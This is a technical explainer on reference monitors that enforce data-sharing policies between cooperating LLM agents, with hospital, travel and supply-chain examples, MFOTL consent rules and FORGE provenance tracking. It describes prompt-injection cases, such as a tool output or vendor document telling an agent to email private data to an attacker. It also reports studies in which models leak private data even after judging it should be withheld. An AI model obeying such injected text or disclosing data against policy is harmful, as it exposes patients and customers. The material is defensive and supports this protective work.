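# Enforcing data-sharing policies between cooperating AI agents with a reference monitor

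## Why cooperating agents over-share, and what a reference monitor is

Software agents built on large language models often work in teams. One agent plans the work, another queries a database, others write to customers, and they coordinate by sending each other messages. These messages carry personal and confidential data, much of which reaches agents that don't need it. A reference monitor is a component outside the agents that every message or action must pass through. It allows, alters or stops each one according to a policy, which is a set of written rules about which data may go from which sender to which recipient, and under what conditions. The idea comes from operating-system security in the early 1970s. It has only recently been applied to language-model agents, which mostly exchange free text. Free text is much harder to check than a program's request to open a file.

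### Agents and the frameworks that connect them

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next. The model reads a task, drafts a plan, calls tools such as a database search or an email service, reads the results and adjusts the plan. A development framework supplies the code that delivers messages between agents, runs their tool calls and carries text to and from the model. AG2, which grew out of AutoGen, and LangGraph are two widely used open-source frameworks.

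Frameworks differ in how they decide which agent speaks and which agents receive the message. In a fixed sequence, the developer lays out the exchanges in advance. In LangGraph, for example, the developer defines a graph of agents and tools, and each agent can pass work only to its successors in the graph. In a group chat, the order is decided as the conversation runs. AG2's documentation page *GroupChat* describes a manager that, in each round, selects an agent to speak, receives its message, and broadcasts it to every other agent in the group. By default the manager uses a language model to pick the next speaker, so the developer does not know the order beforehand. All the agents share one conversation, which lets them build on each other's work.

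Controlling the order in which agents speak does not control who receives their messages. AG2 can make agents take turns in a strict rotation, or forbid one agent from speaking directly after another, but every message still goes to the whole group. Fixed workflows have a similar problem. A LangGraph workflow has a shared data structure called "State", and whatever the developer puts there is passed from step to step.

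More than one product uses broadcasting. Microsoft documents the same arrangement for group chats in its Agent Framework, where all agents see the full conversation history. AG2 has moved its original group-chat code into maintenance mode, and version 1.0 replaces it with channels run by a central hub. According to AG2's migration guide, *Migration · Group Chat*, some of those channels admit only two parties, but the full transcript is still one of the default views that the new channels give participants.

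### A hospital outreach team

A hospital application shows how broadcasting affects patient data. In *Safeguard-by-Development*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to test Maris, their reference monitor for teams of agents. Maris has two designs, and the agent team described here comes from the tests of the second.

A user asks for an outreach campaign on diabetes prevention among patients aged 45 to 65. The Supervisor agent divides the work. The Epidemiologist turns the request into search criteria, a condition and an age range. The Data Analyst runs the query on the patient database and reports the matching records, including names and phone numbers. The Outreach agent then writes a text message to each patient.

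The four agents run as a group chat, so the Analyst's report goes to all of them. In one run, the Supervisor's message history contained a patient's identification number, first name and phone number (the records are synthetic). Only the Outreach agent needs those details. The Epidemiologist had finished its part before the query ran, but without enforcement, patient data reached it in 80% of the test tasks, even when it only received messages.

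The theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation of why the Outreach agent may receive the report but the Epidemiologist may not receive the identical text. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy, and the theory does not presume that a flow should be stopped. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, such as health care or education. A complete norm has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the data describes), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. In the hospital, the Analyst may send a patient's phone number to the Outreach agent for a screening reminder. Sending it to the Epidemiologist instead would break the norm, even if the other four parts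 stayed the same. A label such as "confidential" on the phone number could not express this difference, since the number is equally confidential in both cases.

### Three causes of leakage

Broadcasting explains how the data traveled in the hospital. There are at least three reasons why an agent would send data it should withhold in the first place.

In the most ordinary case, agents over-share without anyone being hostile. The Analyst answers the question it was asked but includes every column the database returned, and the framework delivers the answer to everyone in the chat.

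A compromised agent is a team member that an attacker controls. In a group chat, it can get the patient records just by listening, because the manager sends them to it along with everything else. It can also ask another agent for them. For example, a compromised Epidemiologist might request the full records from the Analyst in a message that looks like part of the task.

The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text from outside the team as an instruction. The text can arrive in a user's request or in a tool's output. Cui and colleagues give the example of an email-writing tool whose response contains an instruction to collect all patient email addresses and email them to the attacker. Every agent here is honest, and the Outreach agent has a right to the data. Restricting the audience of the Analyst's report would therefore not help, because the flow to stop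 is the one from the team to the attacker.

These causes need different remedies. A more discreet model would reduce honest over-sharing and might resist some injected text, but it would not help against an agent that an attacker already controls. In all three cases, though, data is about to reach a party that the policy does not permit to have it, so a check at delivery does not need to determine why the data was sent.

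### Why asking for discretion is not enough

The easiest remedy is to instruct the agents to be careful. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Wuhan University and Microsoft, tested this on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent has already gathered material through its tools, some of it private, and must now take a final action such as sending an email. The researchers instructed the model to use "the highest level of discretion and security". The model classified the private items as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked about them directly, but it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases when it had to act. That leak rate is for GPT-4o, and the other seven models in the same test ranged from 27% to 43%.

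The researchers then read the model's reasoning from before the leaks and found that it rarely mentioned privacy. A typical line was "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now". So most of the leakage occurs because the model, with a task to finish, does not apply its knowledge of what is private, rather than because it lacks that knowledge.

If that is right, leaks should fall when a model has to consider whether sharing is appropriate, and they do. Wang and colleagues built PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes the model list each information flow by Nissenbaum's five parts, judge whether each flow is appropriate, and only then write the message. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.06% to 8.32%, while its helpfulness dropped slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale that ends at 3. Leaks were more common when the model judged without writing out its reasons. GPT-4o's rate was then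 11.36%, and the rate for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, nearly doubled from 15.91% to 30.63%.

The researchers also examined all 36 leaks by another model, DeepSeek-R1, with PrivacyChecker in place. In 18, the model identified the data flow but wrongly judged it permissible. In 11, it correctly judged that the data should be withheld, then sent it anyway. Better judgment would not have prevented those 11 leaks, so something other than the model has to block the message.

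Leakage also rose when the agents worked with live tools. With OpenAI's o3 model and the same request for discretion, the rate went from 17.4% on the prepared cases to 26.3% when the agent had to fetch material itself from Gmail and Notion. The rate was similar, at 24.3%, in a version with two agents, one for the sender and one for the receiver. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to failed and redundant tool calls that sometimes retrieved the confidential document and missed the harmless one.

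Training is the other way to reduce over-sharing. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a method that rewards a model for completing a task with only the appropriate information. On PrivacyLens, the leak rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 52.9% to 33.9%, with hardly any loss of helpfulness. The rate did not improve for a Llama model that started at 18.2%. These models are small, and larger ones may well gain more, but a leak in a third of cases is far more than a hospital could accept.

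Some evidence suggests that models are less careful with data when the recipient is another agent. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four models a store of synthetic personal data, a data-governance policy and a request for information. They varied whether the prompt described the recipient as a human user or an automated agent, and whether the answer had to be in plain text or JSON, a structured format with named fields. They kept everything else constant across 222 scenarios in health care, finance, law and corporate records, and collected 3,464 responses.

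| Share of responses that leaked personal data | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipient | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Agent recipient | 94.8% | 83.1% |

In plain text, agents received personal data more often than humans did, by 11.5 percentage points on average and by 24 points in the health-care scenarios. In JSON, the average gap almost disappeared. The rates were very high overall because many of the scenarios pressed the model hard for data, and in a milder set the rate was 12%.

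El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a third kind of recipient, a human software engineer with an identifier and a technical workflow like the agent's. The model disclosed an average of 4.2 fields to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent, and the difference between engineer and agent was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect may therefore apply to technical recipients in general. On Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown the widest gap in the main experiment, the controlled test found no significant effect. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. It seems safe to conclude only that a model's caution toward people does not automatically carry over to messages between agents. The JSON result does not justify relying on format alone, since more than four in five of those structured messages to agents still leaked.

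### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Defenses of the time mostly kept outsiders out and did not help against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs. The report proposed controlling what any program could reach, whatever its author intended. A "reference" is a program's attempt to use data, a device or another program. The monitor compares each reference with a list of what the program's user may do, such as read one file or write to another.

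Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, which security engineers now call complete mediation. If some programs can bypass the check, the security of the system depends on those programs too, and they need the same scrutiny. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

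A Honeywell system of the period shows how a real product could fall short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, so it did not qualify as a reference monitor either.

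The same tests are useful for agents. A privacy instruction in an agent's prompt is not tamper-proof, because injected text enters the same prompt and competes with it. One version of PrivacyChecker comes closer, as a separate tool that reviews a draft before the agent sends it. But the agent has to call the tool, so the check depends on the agent's cooperation. The size requirement is difficult to meet because a language model is useful for reading free text but can't be tested completely. Despite this limitation, the first Maris design uses a language model to detect forbidden data in messages. The second requires typed messages, which have named fields of fixed types instead of free text, so that a conventional program can check them against formal rules.

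Anderson also doubted that anyone could secure a finished system by adding controls to it. Cui and colleagues want developers to protect existing applications without rewriting them, which sounds like what he warned against. They try to avoid this problem by building the monitor into the framework's messaging code, underneath the application. It is fair to ask of any such system whether that code covers every route by which data can leave an agent.

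When the Data Analyst reports its query result under the second Maris design, the monitor intercepts the message before the group-chat manager delivers it. The monitor treats the message as separate flows, one for each recipient and patient record, and checks each flow against the policy. The Outreach agent receives the complete records, but the monitor masks the names, phone numbers and patient numbers in the copies for the Supervisor and the Epidemiologist. Finally, it records what it delivered and when in an event log, which it can consult when the next message arrives.

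## Writing rules about who may receive which data

A reference monitor can only enforce the rules in its policy. Before choosing a notation for those rules, the developer has to decide what data each agent needs to do its job.

### What each hospital agent needs

The table sets the four agents of the hospital outreach team against four items in a patient's record.

| Agent | Patient ID | Name | Phone number | Condition |
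|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | No | No | No | Only as a search term |
| Epidemiologist | No | No | No | Only as a search term |
| Data Analyst | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outreach agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Data Analyst needs all four items because it reads the records. The Outreach agent needs the name and phone number to address the text message, and the condition to explain why the hospital is writing. It needs the patient ID less, only to tell apart patients with the same name, so a stricter developer could withhold the ID with little effect on the agent's work.

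The condition column is the hardest to write a rule for. The Supervisor and the Epidemiologist can't work without the word "diabetes", which appears in the user's request and in the search criteria. The word becomes medical information about someone only when it is linked to a person, so keeping it from the Epidemiologist would stop the campaign without protecting anyone. It is easier to miss that a name alone can disclose a diagnosis. Everyone in the chat knows that the Analyst searched for patients with diabetes, so any name in the result identifies someone with the condition, even if the message never mentions it. Hiding only the phone numbers would therefore not be enough.

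The table leads to these rules:

- The Data Analyst may send patient records to the Outreach agent.
- No agent may send names, phone numbers or patient IDs from those records to the Supervisor or the Epidemiologist.
- Any agent may send search criteria to any other.

The second rule has to cover every sender, because the Outreach agent holds the same data as the Analyst. When Cui and colleagues tested the first Maris design, the Outreach agent's drafts carried patients' names and conditions, and the group chat delivered those drafts to the planning agent too.

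Tools also receive data and need a row of their own. In the same tests, the Outreach agent passed each patient's name, gender, age, phone number and reason for contact to a tool that drafts text messages, which is often an outside service. Cui and colleagues judged that the tool did not need the gender, age or phone number. Their rule also masks the name, which is stricter than the stated requirement but may be sensible, since the tool can draft a message around a placeholder. Someone with only the rule could not tell whether the extra restriction was deliberate, which is a good reason to keep the table next to the policy.

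### The first Maris manifest

The first Maris design keeps its policy in a manifest, a JSON file separate from the agents' code. Each rule has five parts.

| Part of a rule | What it holds | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Flow type | The kind of exchange that the rule covers | `agent_transitions` (agent to agent) |
| `message_source` | The sender, or an asterisk for any sender | `data_analyst` |
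| `message_destination` | The recipient | `planner` |
| `disallow_item` | The data that may not pass | `name`, `phone_number` |
| `pet_action` | What the monitor does on a violation: block, mask or warn | `block` |

The flow types cover messages between agents and an agent's exchanges with its tools, its language model and the user. A language model counts as a recipient because it may run on the servers of another company, which could log whatever it receives. Users also count as recipients. For example, OptiGuide, a supply-chain application in the same tests, answers questions such as what would happen if one supplier stopped shipping to one coffee roaster. Its manifest masks suppliers' capacities and roasting costs in the answers because a user could otherwise ask for the database's contents.

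The entries under `disallow_item` are categories, not literal search terms. If the list contains "address", the language model that inspects the message checks for any physical address. Rules are therefore short and easy to write, and a hospital administrator could read one without training.

The complete hospital manifest has seven rules. The team in those tests had a Planner instead of a Supervisor, and a fifth agent, the Critic, which reviewed the others' replies. Three rules block the Data Analyst's messages to the Planner, the Epidemiologist and the Critic if the messages contain a name, email address, age, gender or phone number. Another three mask personal details in the Outreach agent's messages to the same three agents. The last rule masks the input to the text-writing tool.

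The manifest has a gap when compared with the need-to-know table, because the Analyst's rules include neither the patient ID nor the condition. A message such as "Patient P12345 has diabetes" contains none of the five forbidden categories, although anyone with access to the patient database could look up the number. The inspecting model might still flag the message, but the rule does not require it to.

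The manifest also omits two parameters of Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Its fields correspond to the sender, the recipient and the type of information. It has no field for the subject of the information, so it cannot treat a patient's phone number differently from the clinic's. It also lacks a field for the terms on which data may move, such as the patient's consent.

### The schema that AG2 adopted

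AG2 built Maris into its framework as a feature called policy-guided safeguards. According to AG2's *Safeguards*, a policy is still a JSON structure of rules with a source, a destination and an action. The main change is a `check_method` field, which lets the developer choose how the monitor looks for violations.

If the value is `regex`, the rule needs a `pattern`, a regular expression that describes a sequence of characters, such as three digits followed by a hyphen. If the value is `llm`, a language model reads the message, and the developer supplies either a list of forbidden items, as in the original manifest, or a `custom_prompt` with their own instructions. An optional `activation_message` replaces whatever the monitor removes.

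The custom prompt lets a policy cover more than personal data. In AG2's version of the hospital application, the text-writing tool returns a prompt injection with each draft. One rule in the policy masks phone and social security numbers sent from the Analyst to the Planner, and another uses a language model to look for injected instructions in the tool's output and block them.

In this schema, the rule "no phone numbers to the Supervisor" looks like this:

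```json
{
  "inter_agent_safeguards": {
    "agent_transitions": [
      {
        "message_source": "*",
        "message_destination": "supervisor",
        "check_method": "regex",
        "pattern": "\\b\\d{3}-\\d{3}-\\d{4}\\b",
        "action": "mask",
        "activation_message": "[phone number removed]"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The asterisk makes the rule apply to every sender. The pattern matches groups of three, three and four digits separated by hyphens, the format of phone numbers in the hospital's synthetic records. The monitor replaces any matching text and delivers the rest of the message.

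These safeguards are part of AG2's original framework, which now receives only critical and security fixes, so the schema is unlikely to gain new features.

### Typed messages and flow rules

To enforce a rule on free text, the monitor has to search each message for restricted data, such as a phone number. The second Maris design avoids this search by restricting agents to structured messages with fixed fields. Cui and colleagues made this change for three reasons. A program can log structured messages in a form that suits formal checking. It can also determine what an agent did without the error-prone step of interpreting prose. Finally, an attacker has less room to hide instructions in fixed fields than in free text.

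The developer starts with an action specification, a file that lists the tools each agent may call and the messages it may send. For example, the Data Analyst may call `get_patients_by_condition`, which takes a condition as text and a minimum and maximum age as whole numbers. It may also send a query result, which holds a task identifier, a list of patients and a count. Maris can produce the specification automatically by copying the tool definitions from the application's code and prompting a language model to design the message formats, based on the task and each agent's role.

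While the team is running, each agent has to produce JSON that names one of its listed actions and fills in the fields. If the action is not on the agent's list, or a field is missing or has the wrong type, Maris returns an error message and the agent tries again, up to a limit the developer sets.

Maris then translates the specification into a signature file, which lists every kind of event that a rule can mention. A simplified version for the Analyst has two lines:

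```
get_patients_by_condition(agent: string, condition: string,
                          max_age: int, min_age: int)
send_patient_query_results(from: string, to: string,
                           patient_id: string, first_name: string, phone: string)
```

Each line is a predicate, a template for a statement about one event. Maris adds the `agent` field to tool calls and the `from` and `to` fields to messages, so rules can refer to who acted and who received the data. Maris creates one event for each combination of recipient and patient, so if an agent sends a report on 20 patients to a group chat with three other agents, the monitor checks 60 events.

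A flow rule declares that a certain event must never occur. This one keeps query results from the Epidemiologist:

```
NOT send_patient_query_results(from, "epidemiologist", patient_id, first_name, phone)
```

The word in quotation marks is a fixed value. The others are variables and match anything, so the rule holds for every sender and every patient. To become part of a policy, the formula needs a name and an action. The rule about the Supervisor and phone numbers then reads:

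```yaml
- name: no_phone_to_supervisor
  formula: NOT send_patient_query_results(from, "supervisor", patient_id, first_name, phone)
  action: mask
  mask_fields: [phone]
  mask_value: "[phone number removed]"
```

Although the two versions of the rule have the same purpose, they don't stop the same messages.

| Message to the Supervisor | AG2 rule with a pattern | Typed flow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Query result with 555-010-4477 in the phone field | Masks the number | Masks the number |
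| Query result with (555) 010 4477 in the phone field | Misses it | Masks the number |
| Query result with the number in the name field | Masks the number | Misses it |
| Different type of message with a patient's number | Masks the number | Misses it |
| Message with the clinic's own public number | Masks it needlessly | Delivers it |

The AG2 rule matches characters wherever they occur. Changing its check method to a language model would catch the number with parentheses, but the result would then depend on the model's judgment. The typed rule works by position, so it masks the phone field whatever the field contains and leaves phone numbers everywhere else unmasked.

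The protection a typed rule gives therefore depends on how tightly the message formats restrict each field. A field for a patient's age can hold only a number, but a text field called "notes" could hold an entire patient record, and a flow rule about the phone field would not affect it. Since a language model may have designed the formats, the developer should review them as carefully as the rules and remove any text field that the work does not require.

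Typed messages also identify the person the data is about, which the first manifest does not. Suppose patient P12345 has asked the hospital not to use their data for outreach. A rule with that ID in quotation marks and a variable for the recipient would withhold this patient's record from the whole team but let the other records through. The same notation can express conditions about time and consent, because its formulas can refer to earlier events.

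### What happens to data that no rule mentions

Every policy needs a default for flows that its rules do not cover, which the monitor can either deliver (default allow) or stop (default deny). Both Maris designs use default allow for their flow rules, as do AG2's safeguards. In AG2's source code, *SafeguardEnforcer* attaches a check to an agent's tools, language model or direct messages only if the policy contains a rule for that kind of exchange.

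When data flows are allowed by default, restricting data to one agent requires a prohibition for every other agent. Cui and colleagues' first requirement for the hospital was that medical records from the Data Analyst should go only to the Outreach agent, so the manifest contains three prohibitions, one for each of the other agents. If the hospital added a Billing agent to the group chat, that agent would receive the patient records until somebody wrote a fourth prohibition. A single prohibition with an asterisk as the destination would not work, because it would also block the Outreach agent.

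A rule can also fail to list every data item that the requirement excludes. In the first design's tests, a travel-booking application has an agent that recommends attractions and was supposed to have access only to the destination. The corresponding rule forbids contact details, identity documents, date of birth, billing address and emergency contact, but does not mention the traveler's name or the dates of the trip.

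The travel application also has a Flight Agent and a Hotel Agent, which may belong to different companies. Neither should learn about the customer's booking with the other. In the first design, two rules separate them. One blocks any sender from passing flight booking references and flight times to the Hotel Agent, and the other blocks any sender from passing hotel booking references and dates to the Flight Agent. The second design needs eight rules for the same separation, because each typed rule covers one kind of message to one recipient and the monitor delivers any message that no rule covers.

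Suppose the developer later allows the Flight Agent to send a new type of message, a delay notice with the booking reference and the new arrival time. None of the eight rules includes this message type, so the group chat delivers the notice to the Hotel Agent intact. The first design would work better in this case because its rule checks for flight times in any message, but it would miss a new kind of data that is not on its list, such as a seat number. Developers therefore have to review typed rules whenever the message formats change, and lists of forbidden items whenever the application begins to handle new data.

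Default deny would close these gaps by blocking any agent, message type or data item that the developer had not foreseen. But the developer would then have to foresee all the legitimate traffic. The four hospital agents form 12 pairs of sender and recipient, and a plain version of the campaign uses eight of them. The Supervisor gives instructions to three agents and gets a report from each, the Epidemiologist sends criteria to the Analyst, and the Analyst sends records to the Outreach agent. Eight permissions are easy to write, but a group chat also produces useful exchanges that nobody planned. If a record has no phone number, the Outreach agent might ask the Analyst to look again. Default deny would block that question unless the developer had thought of it. The damage would be greater in AG2's hospital example, because the Planner has instructions to end the whole task if a safeguard reports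 a violation.

Still, a developer will probably notice a missing permission in the first test, because it interrupts the task. If a prohibition is missing, the task keeps running, and patient data may go to the wrong agent for months before anyone notices. This is a strong argument for default deny with medical records, but for search criteria it would add very little protection for the extra work.

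The second design makes it possible to combine the two. Its logic can express "only" in a single formula:

```
send_patient_query_results(from, to, patient_id, first_name, phone)
  IMPLIES to = "outreach"
```

Only the Outreach agent may receive a query result. This rule excludes the Billing agent even if that agent is added after the rule is written. Rules of this form also keep the policy short. If two message types carry patient data and two agents must not receive them, a developer needs four prohibitions, or six if a third such agent joins. Two "only" rules, one for each message type, would be enough for any number of agents.

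This formula does not cover new message types, but in the second design an agent cannot send a message type that is missing from its action specification. Message types are therefore denied by default, while recipients are allowed by default. The developer has to edit the specification before an agent can send a delay notice, and that would be a natural point for Maris to require a rule about who may receive it.

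### Checking a policy before it runs

Policies grow as applications change, and rules written months apart can interfere with each other. For the first design, Cui and colleagues built a check for conflicting or redundant rules with Coq (since renamed Rocq), a program for writing and verifying formal proofs. Two rules conflict if, for example, one blocks phone numbers from the Analyst to the Planner and the other only masks them. A rule is redundant if another already covers it, as a rule for any sender covers a rule for the Analyst alone. Redundant rules do no harm until a developer relaxes one of them and wrongly assumes that the data can now pass.

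The second design runs four checks when it loads a policy, and it rejects the policy with an error message if any of them fails:

- Each rule must have a name, a formula and an action, all of the correct type.
- The action must be block, mask or warn, and a mask rule must list the fields to mask.
- The formula must be valid and must match the signature file. MonPoly, the program that later evaluates the rules, performs this check.
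- The fields to mask must exist in the signature file.

The comparison with the signature file is the most valuable of these checks because it catches rules about events that can never happen. In Cui and colleagues' published examples, the specification defines a message called `patient_query_result`, but the sample rules mistakenly refer to `patient_query_results`. MonPoly would not load the two together. A system without this check would load the rules, but they would not protect anyone.

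Some mistakes produce a valid formula with the wrong meaning. If the developer forgets the quotation marks around "epidemiologist", the word becomes a variable that matches every recipient, and the rule also stops the records from reaching the Outreach agent. All four checks also examine one rule at a time and do not look for conflicts between rules. They do not search the signature file for message types that no rule mentions, so they would not flag the delay notice.

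AG2 also validates a policy's format on loading and reports how many rules it loaded. That number can be misleading, because a valid regular expression can still match nothing. The hospital example in AG2's guide has this flaw. JSON requires two backslashes where a regular expression needs one, but the guide prints the doubled backslashes in a type of Python string that needs only one. If a developer copied the rule as printed, its pattern would match only text with actual backslashes and would never find a phone number. The code in AG2's *Maris*, a demonstration of the same application, has the correct version, but another of its sample rules calls the list of forbidden items `disallowed`, where the guide calls it `disallow_item`. The surest way to find such errors is to test every rule on an invented message it should stop and another it should let through.

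## Writing rules that depend on time, consent or where data came from

The hospital's flow rules apply to one message at a time, so they can depend only on who sends which data to whom. Some requirements also depend on what happened earlier. A hospital may want to contact patients only if it has looked up their records recently, and a company may use a supplier's figures only while the supplier consents. An email may be harmless or a serious leak depending on which files the agent read before writing it. The second Maris design uses metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) for rules about time and consent. FORGE, a reference monitor from another research group, uses the rule language Datalog for rules about where data came from.

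### Operators for past events

The name MFOTL describes what the logic adds to a simple list of prohibitions. "First-order" refers to variables, which the flow rules already use. "Temporal" means that they can refer to other moments, and "metric" means that they can measure the time in between. Most rules about the past need only four constructions:

- `ONCE p` is true if p is true now or was true at any earlier moment.
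- `ONCE[0,3600] p` is true if p was true at some moment in the last 3,600 seconds, including now.
- `EXISTS x. p` is true if at least one value of x makes p true.
- `p SINCE q` is true if q was true at some moment, and p has been true at every later moment up to now.

A "moment" here is an entry in the event log. This invented log has four, with the time in seconds after each @ sign:

```
@0     query("diabetes")
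@1000  pause("outreach")
@3000  query("asthma")
@4000  send("outreach")
```

The table shows whether each formula is true at each of these times.

| Formula | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ONCE query("diabetes")` | True | True | True | True |
| `ONCE[0,3600] query("diabetes")` | True | True | True | False |
| `EXISTS c. ONCE[0,3600] query(c)` | True | True | True | True |
| `(NOT pause("outreach")) SINCE query("diabetes")` | True | False | False | False |

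By 4,000 seconds, the diabetes query is too old for the one-hour window. The formula with `EXISTS` is still true because it accepts a query about any condition, and the asthma query is only 1,000 seconds old. The last formula means "nobody has paused the outreach since the diabetes query". It becomes false at the pause and would stay false until someone ran the diabetes query again.

In `φ SINCE ψ`, ψ marks the start and φ has to hold from then on. The syntax table that Cui and colleagues published with Maris reverses the two, explaining the formula as "ψ has held since φ was true". MonPoly evaluates the formulas for Maris, so MonPoly's definition applies. The formal semantics in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, by Basin, Krstić and colleagues, match the definition in the list above.

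### The hospital's freshness rule

Cui and colleagues' hospital policy lets the Outreach agent send messages only if an agent has queried the patient database within the past hour. They wanted to avoid contacting patients who had since opted out, changed their phone number or become ineligible, in line with the accuracy principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With its variables renamed, the published rule is:

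```
send_outreach_messages(sender, text, recipients) IMPLIES
  (EXISTS caller, illness, oldest, youngest.
     ONCE[0,3600] get_patients_by_condition(caller, illness, oldest, youngest))
```

Whenever the event before `IMPLIES` occurs, the part after it must be true. To test the rule, the researchers shifted the sending time to more than an hour after the query, and Maris blocked the messages in all 20 tasks.

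The rule does not require the query to concern the patients who receive the messages. None of the four variables after `EXISTS` appears in the first line, so a query for any condition and any age range satisfies it. Suppose the Data Analyst looks up patients with diabetes at 9:00, and one of them changes their phone number at 10:30. At 11:00 the Analyst looks up patients with asthma for a different campaign. If the Outreach agent sends the diabetes messages at 11:10 using the list from 9:00, the asthma query satisfies the rule, and a stranger may receive a text about someone else's diabetes. The published test could not reveal this because its logs had no other query inside the window.

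An example that comes with MonPoly avoids the problem. Its policy is that anyone who publishes a report must have had approval for it within the last seven days:

```
publish(?r) IMPLIES ONCE[0,7d] approve(?r)
```

The variable `?r` appears on both sides, so approval of one report does not permit the publication of another.

Editing the hospital formula would not be enough to achieve the same thing. The sending event holds the whole patient list in one field, and the query event contains the search terms but not the patients it found. The developer would first have to change the sending tool so that the Outreach agent calls it once for each patient. A rule could then link each call to the Analyst's report on that patient:

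```
send_outreach_message(agent, patient_id, phone, text) IMPLIES
  (EXISTS from, first_name.
     ONCE[0,3600] send_patient_query_results(from, "outreach", patient_id, first_name, phone))
```

Both events now have to contain the same patient ID and phone number. The asthma query would no longer help unless it returned the same patient with the same number, in which case the record really is fresh.

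This version still has a weakness because the hour begins when the Analyst reports a record, which may be long after the query. If the Analyst resent an old result, the record would look new. Maris checks the format of a tool's result but does not log the contents until an agent sends them in a message. To fix this, Maris would also have to log query results as events.

### Consent that can end and begin again

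A freshness rule is an indirect way of respecting people's wishes, since a patient can opt out ten minutes after a query. If the application logs each consent and each withdrawal as an event, a rule can refer to them directly. Cui and colleagues did this for OptiGuide, the supply-chain application, in which an agent needs a supplier's consent before it retrieves that supplier's capacity and costs. They wrote one rule for each of three suppliers. The first is equivalent to this formula:

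```
get_supplier_data(agent, "supplier1") IMPLIES
  NOT (ONCE supplier_revoke("supplier1")) AND
  (ONCE supplier_consent("supplier1"))
```

The agent may retrieve the data if the supplier has consented and has never revoked its consent. This rule still blocks the agent if the supplier revokes its consent and later gives it again, because the old revocation remains in the log and `ONCE supplier_revoke("supplier1")` stays true forever.

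| Time | Event | Published rule | Rule with `SINCE` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supplier consents | Access open | Access open |
| 10 | Supplier revokes consent | Access closed | Access closed |
| 20 | Supplier consents again | Access closed | Access open |
| 30 | Agent requests the data | Blocked | Allowed |

In the published test, a simulator added consent events for all the suppliers and then revocations. Maris correctly blocked every request, but no supplier consented a second time, so the test could not reveal the mistake. The mistake does not leak data, but it means that a supplier's renewed consent has no effect, and an operator who wanted to restore access might be tempted to delete the revocation from the log.

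The right condition is that the supplier has not revoked its consent since last giving it:

```
get_supplier_data(agent, supplier) IMPLIES
  ((NOT supplier_revoke(supplier)) SINCE supplier_consent(supplier))
```

At time 30, MonPoly finds the consent at 20 and no revocation after it, so the agent gets the data. At time 15, the only consent would be the one at 0, which was revoked at 10, so Maris would block the request. The variable `supplier` also replaces the three separate rules. Under the published policy, a request for a fourth supplier's data would match no rule, and Maris would allow it without consent.

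This formula needs its outer parentheses. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives a grammar in which `SINCE` binds more loosely than `IMPLIES`. Without the parentheses, MonPoly would group the request with the revocation, and a revocation would matter only if it happened at the same moment as a request.

A developer who followed the wording in the Maris table would swap the two sides and write `supplier_consent("supplier1") SINCE (NOT supplier_revoke("supplier1"))`. This formula is true at any moment without a revocation, even if the supplier has never consented, because the starting point can be "now" and the left side only has to hold after it. The rule would then permit almost every request. For the same reason, a consent would override a revocation in the same log entry even in the correct version, so the application should log them separately.

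### Rules about where data came from

An event log shows what happened before an agent sent an email, but not which of those events influenced it. In a team of agents, many earlier events have nothing to do with the message the monitor is checking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which tracks provenance, the record of which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced an action.

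FORGE stores this record as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an edge to every later event it may have directly influenced. For example, when a language model writes a message, FORGE adds an edge to the new message from each message in the model's input. FORGE cannot determine which of those inputs the model used, so it includes them all. This can make the monitor block too much, but leaving out an edge could hide a leak.

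The policy consists of Datalog facts and rules. A fact such as `UntrustedInput(v3)` records that event v3 brought in text from an untrusted source. A rule has its conclusion to the left of `:-` and its conditions to the right, and the conclusion follows if all the conditions are true. Datalog treats a statement as false if it is not among the facts and cannot be derived from them using the rules.

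In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address, and the agent obeys it. The last two columns of the table show which events receive the labels "untrusted" and "secret".

| Event | What happens | Untrusted | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | No | No |
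| v1 | The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document | No | No |
| v2 | The agent calls a tool to read the document | No | No |
| v3 | The tool returns the document with the injected instruction | Yes | No |
| v4 | The agent calls the tool to read a sensitive internal file | Yes | No |
| v5 | The tool returns the sensitive file | Yes | Yes |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outside recipient | Yes | Yes |

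Five rules, shown here with longer variable names, produce the labels and the decision:

```
Tainted(event)   :- UntrustedInput(event).
Tainted(event)   :- DependsOn(event, earlier), Tainted(earlier).
HasSecret(event) :- SensitiveInput(event).
HasSecret(event) :- DependsOn(event, earlier), HasSecret(earlier).
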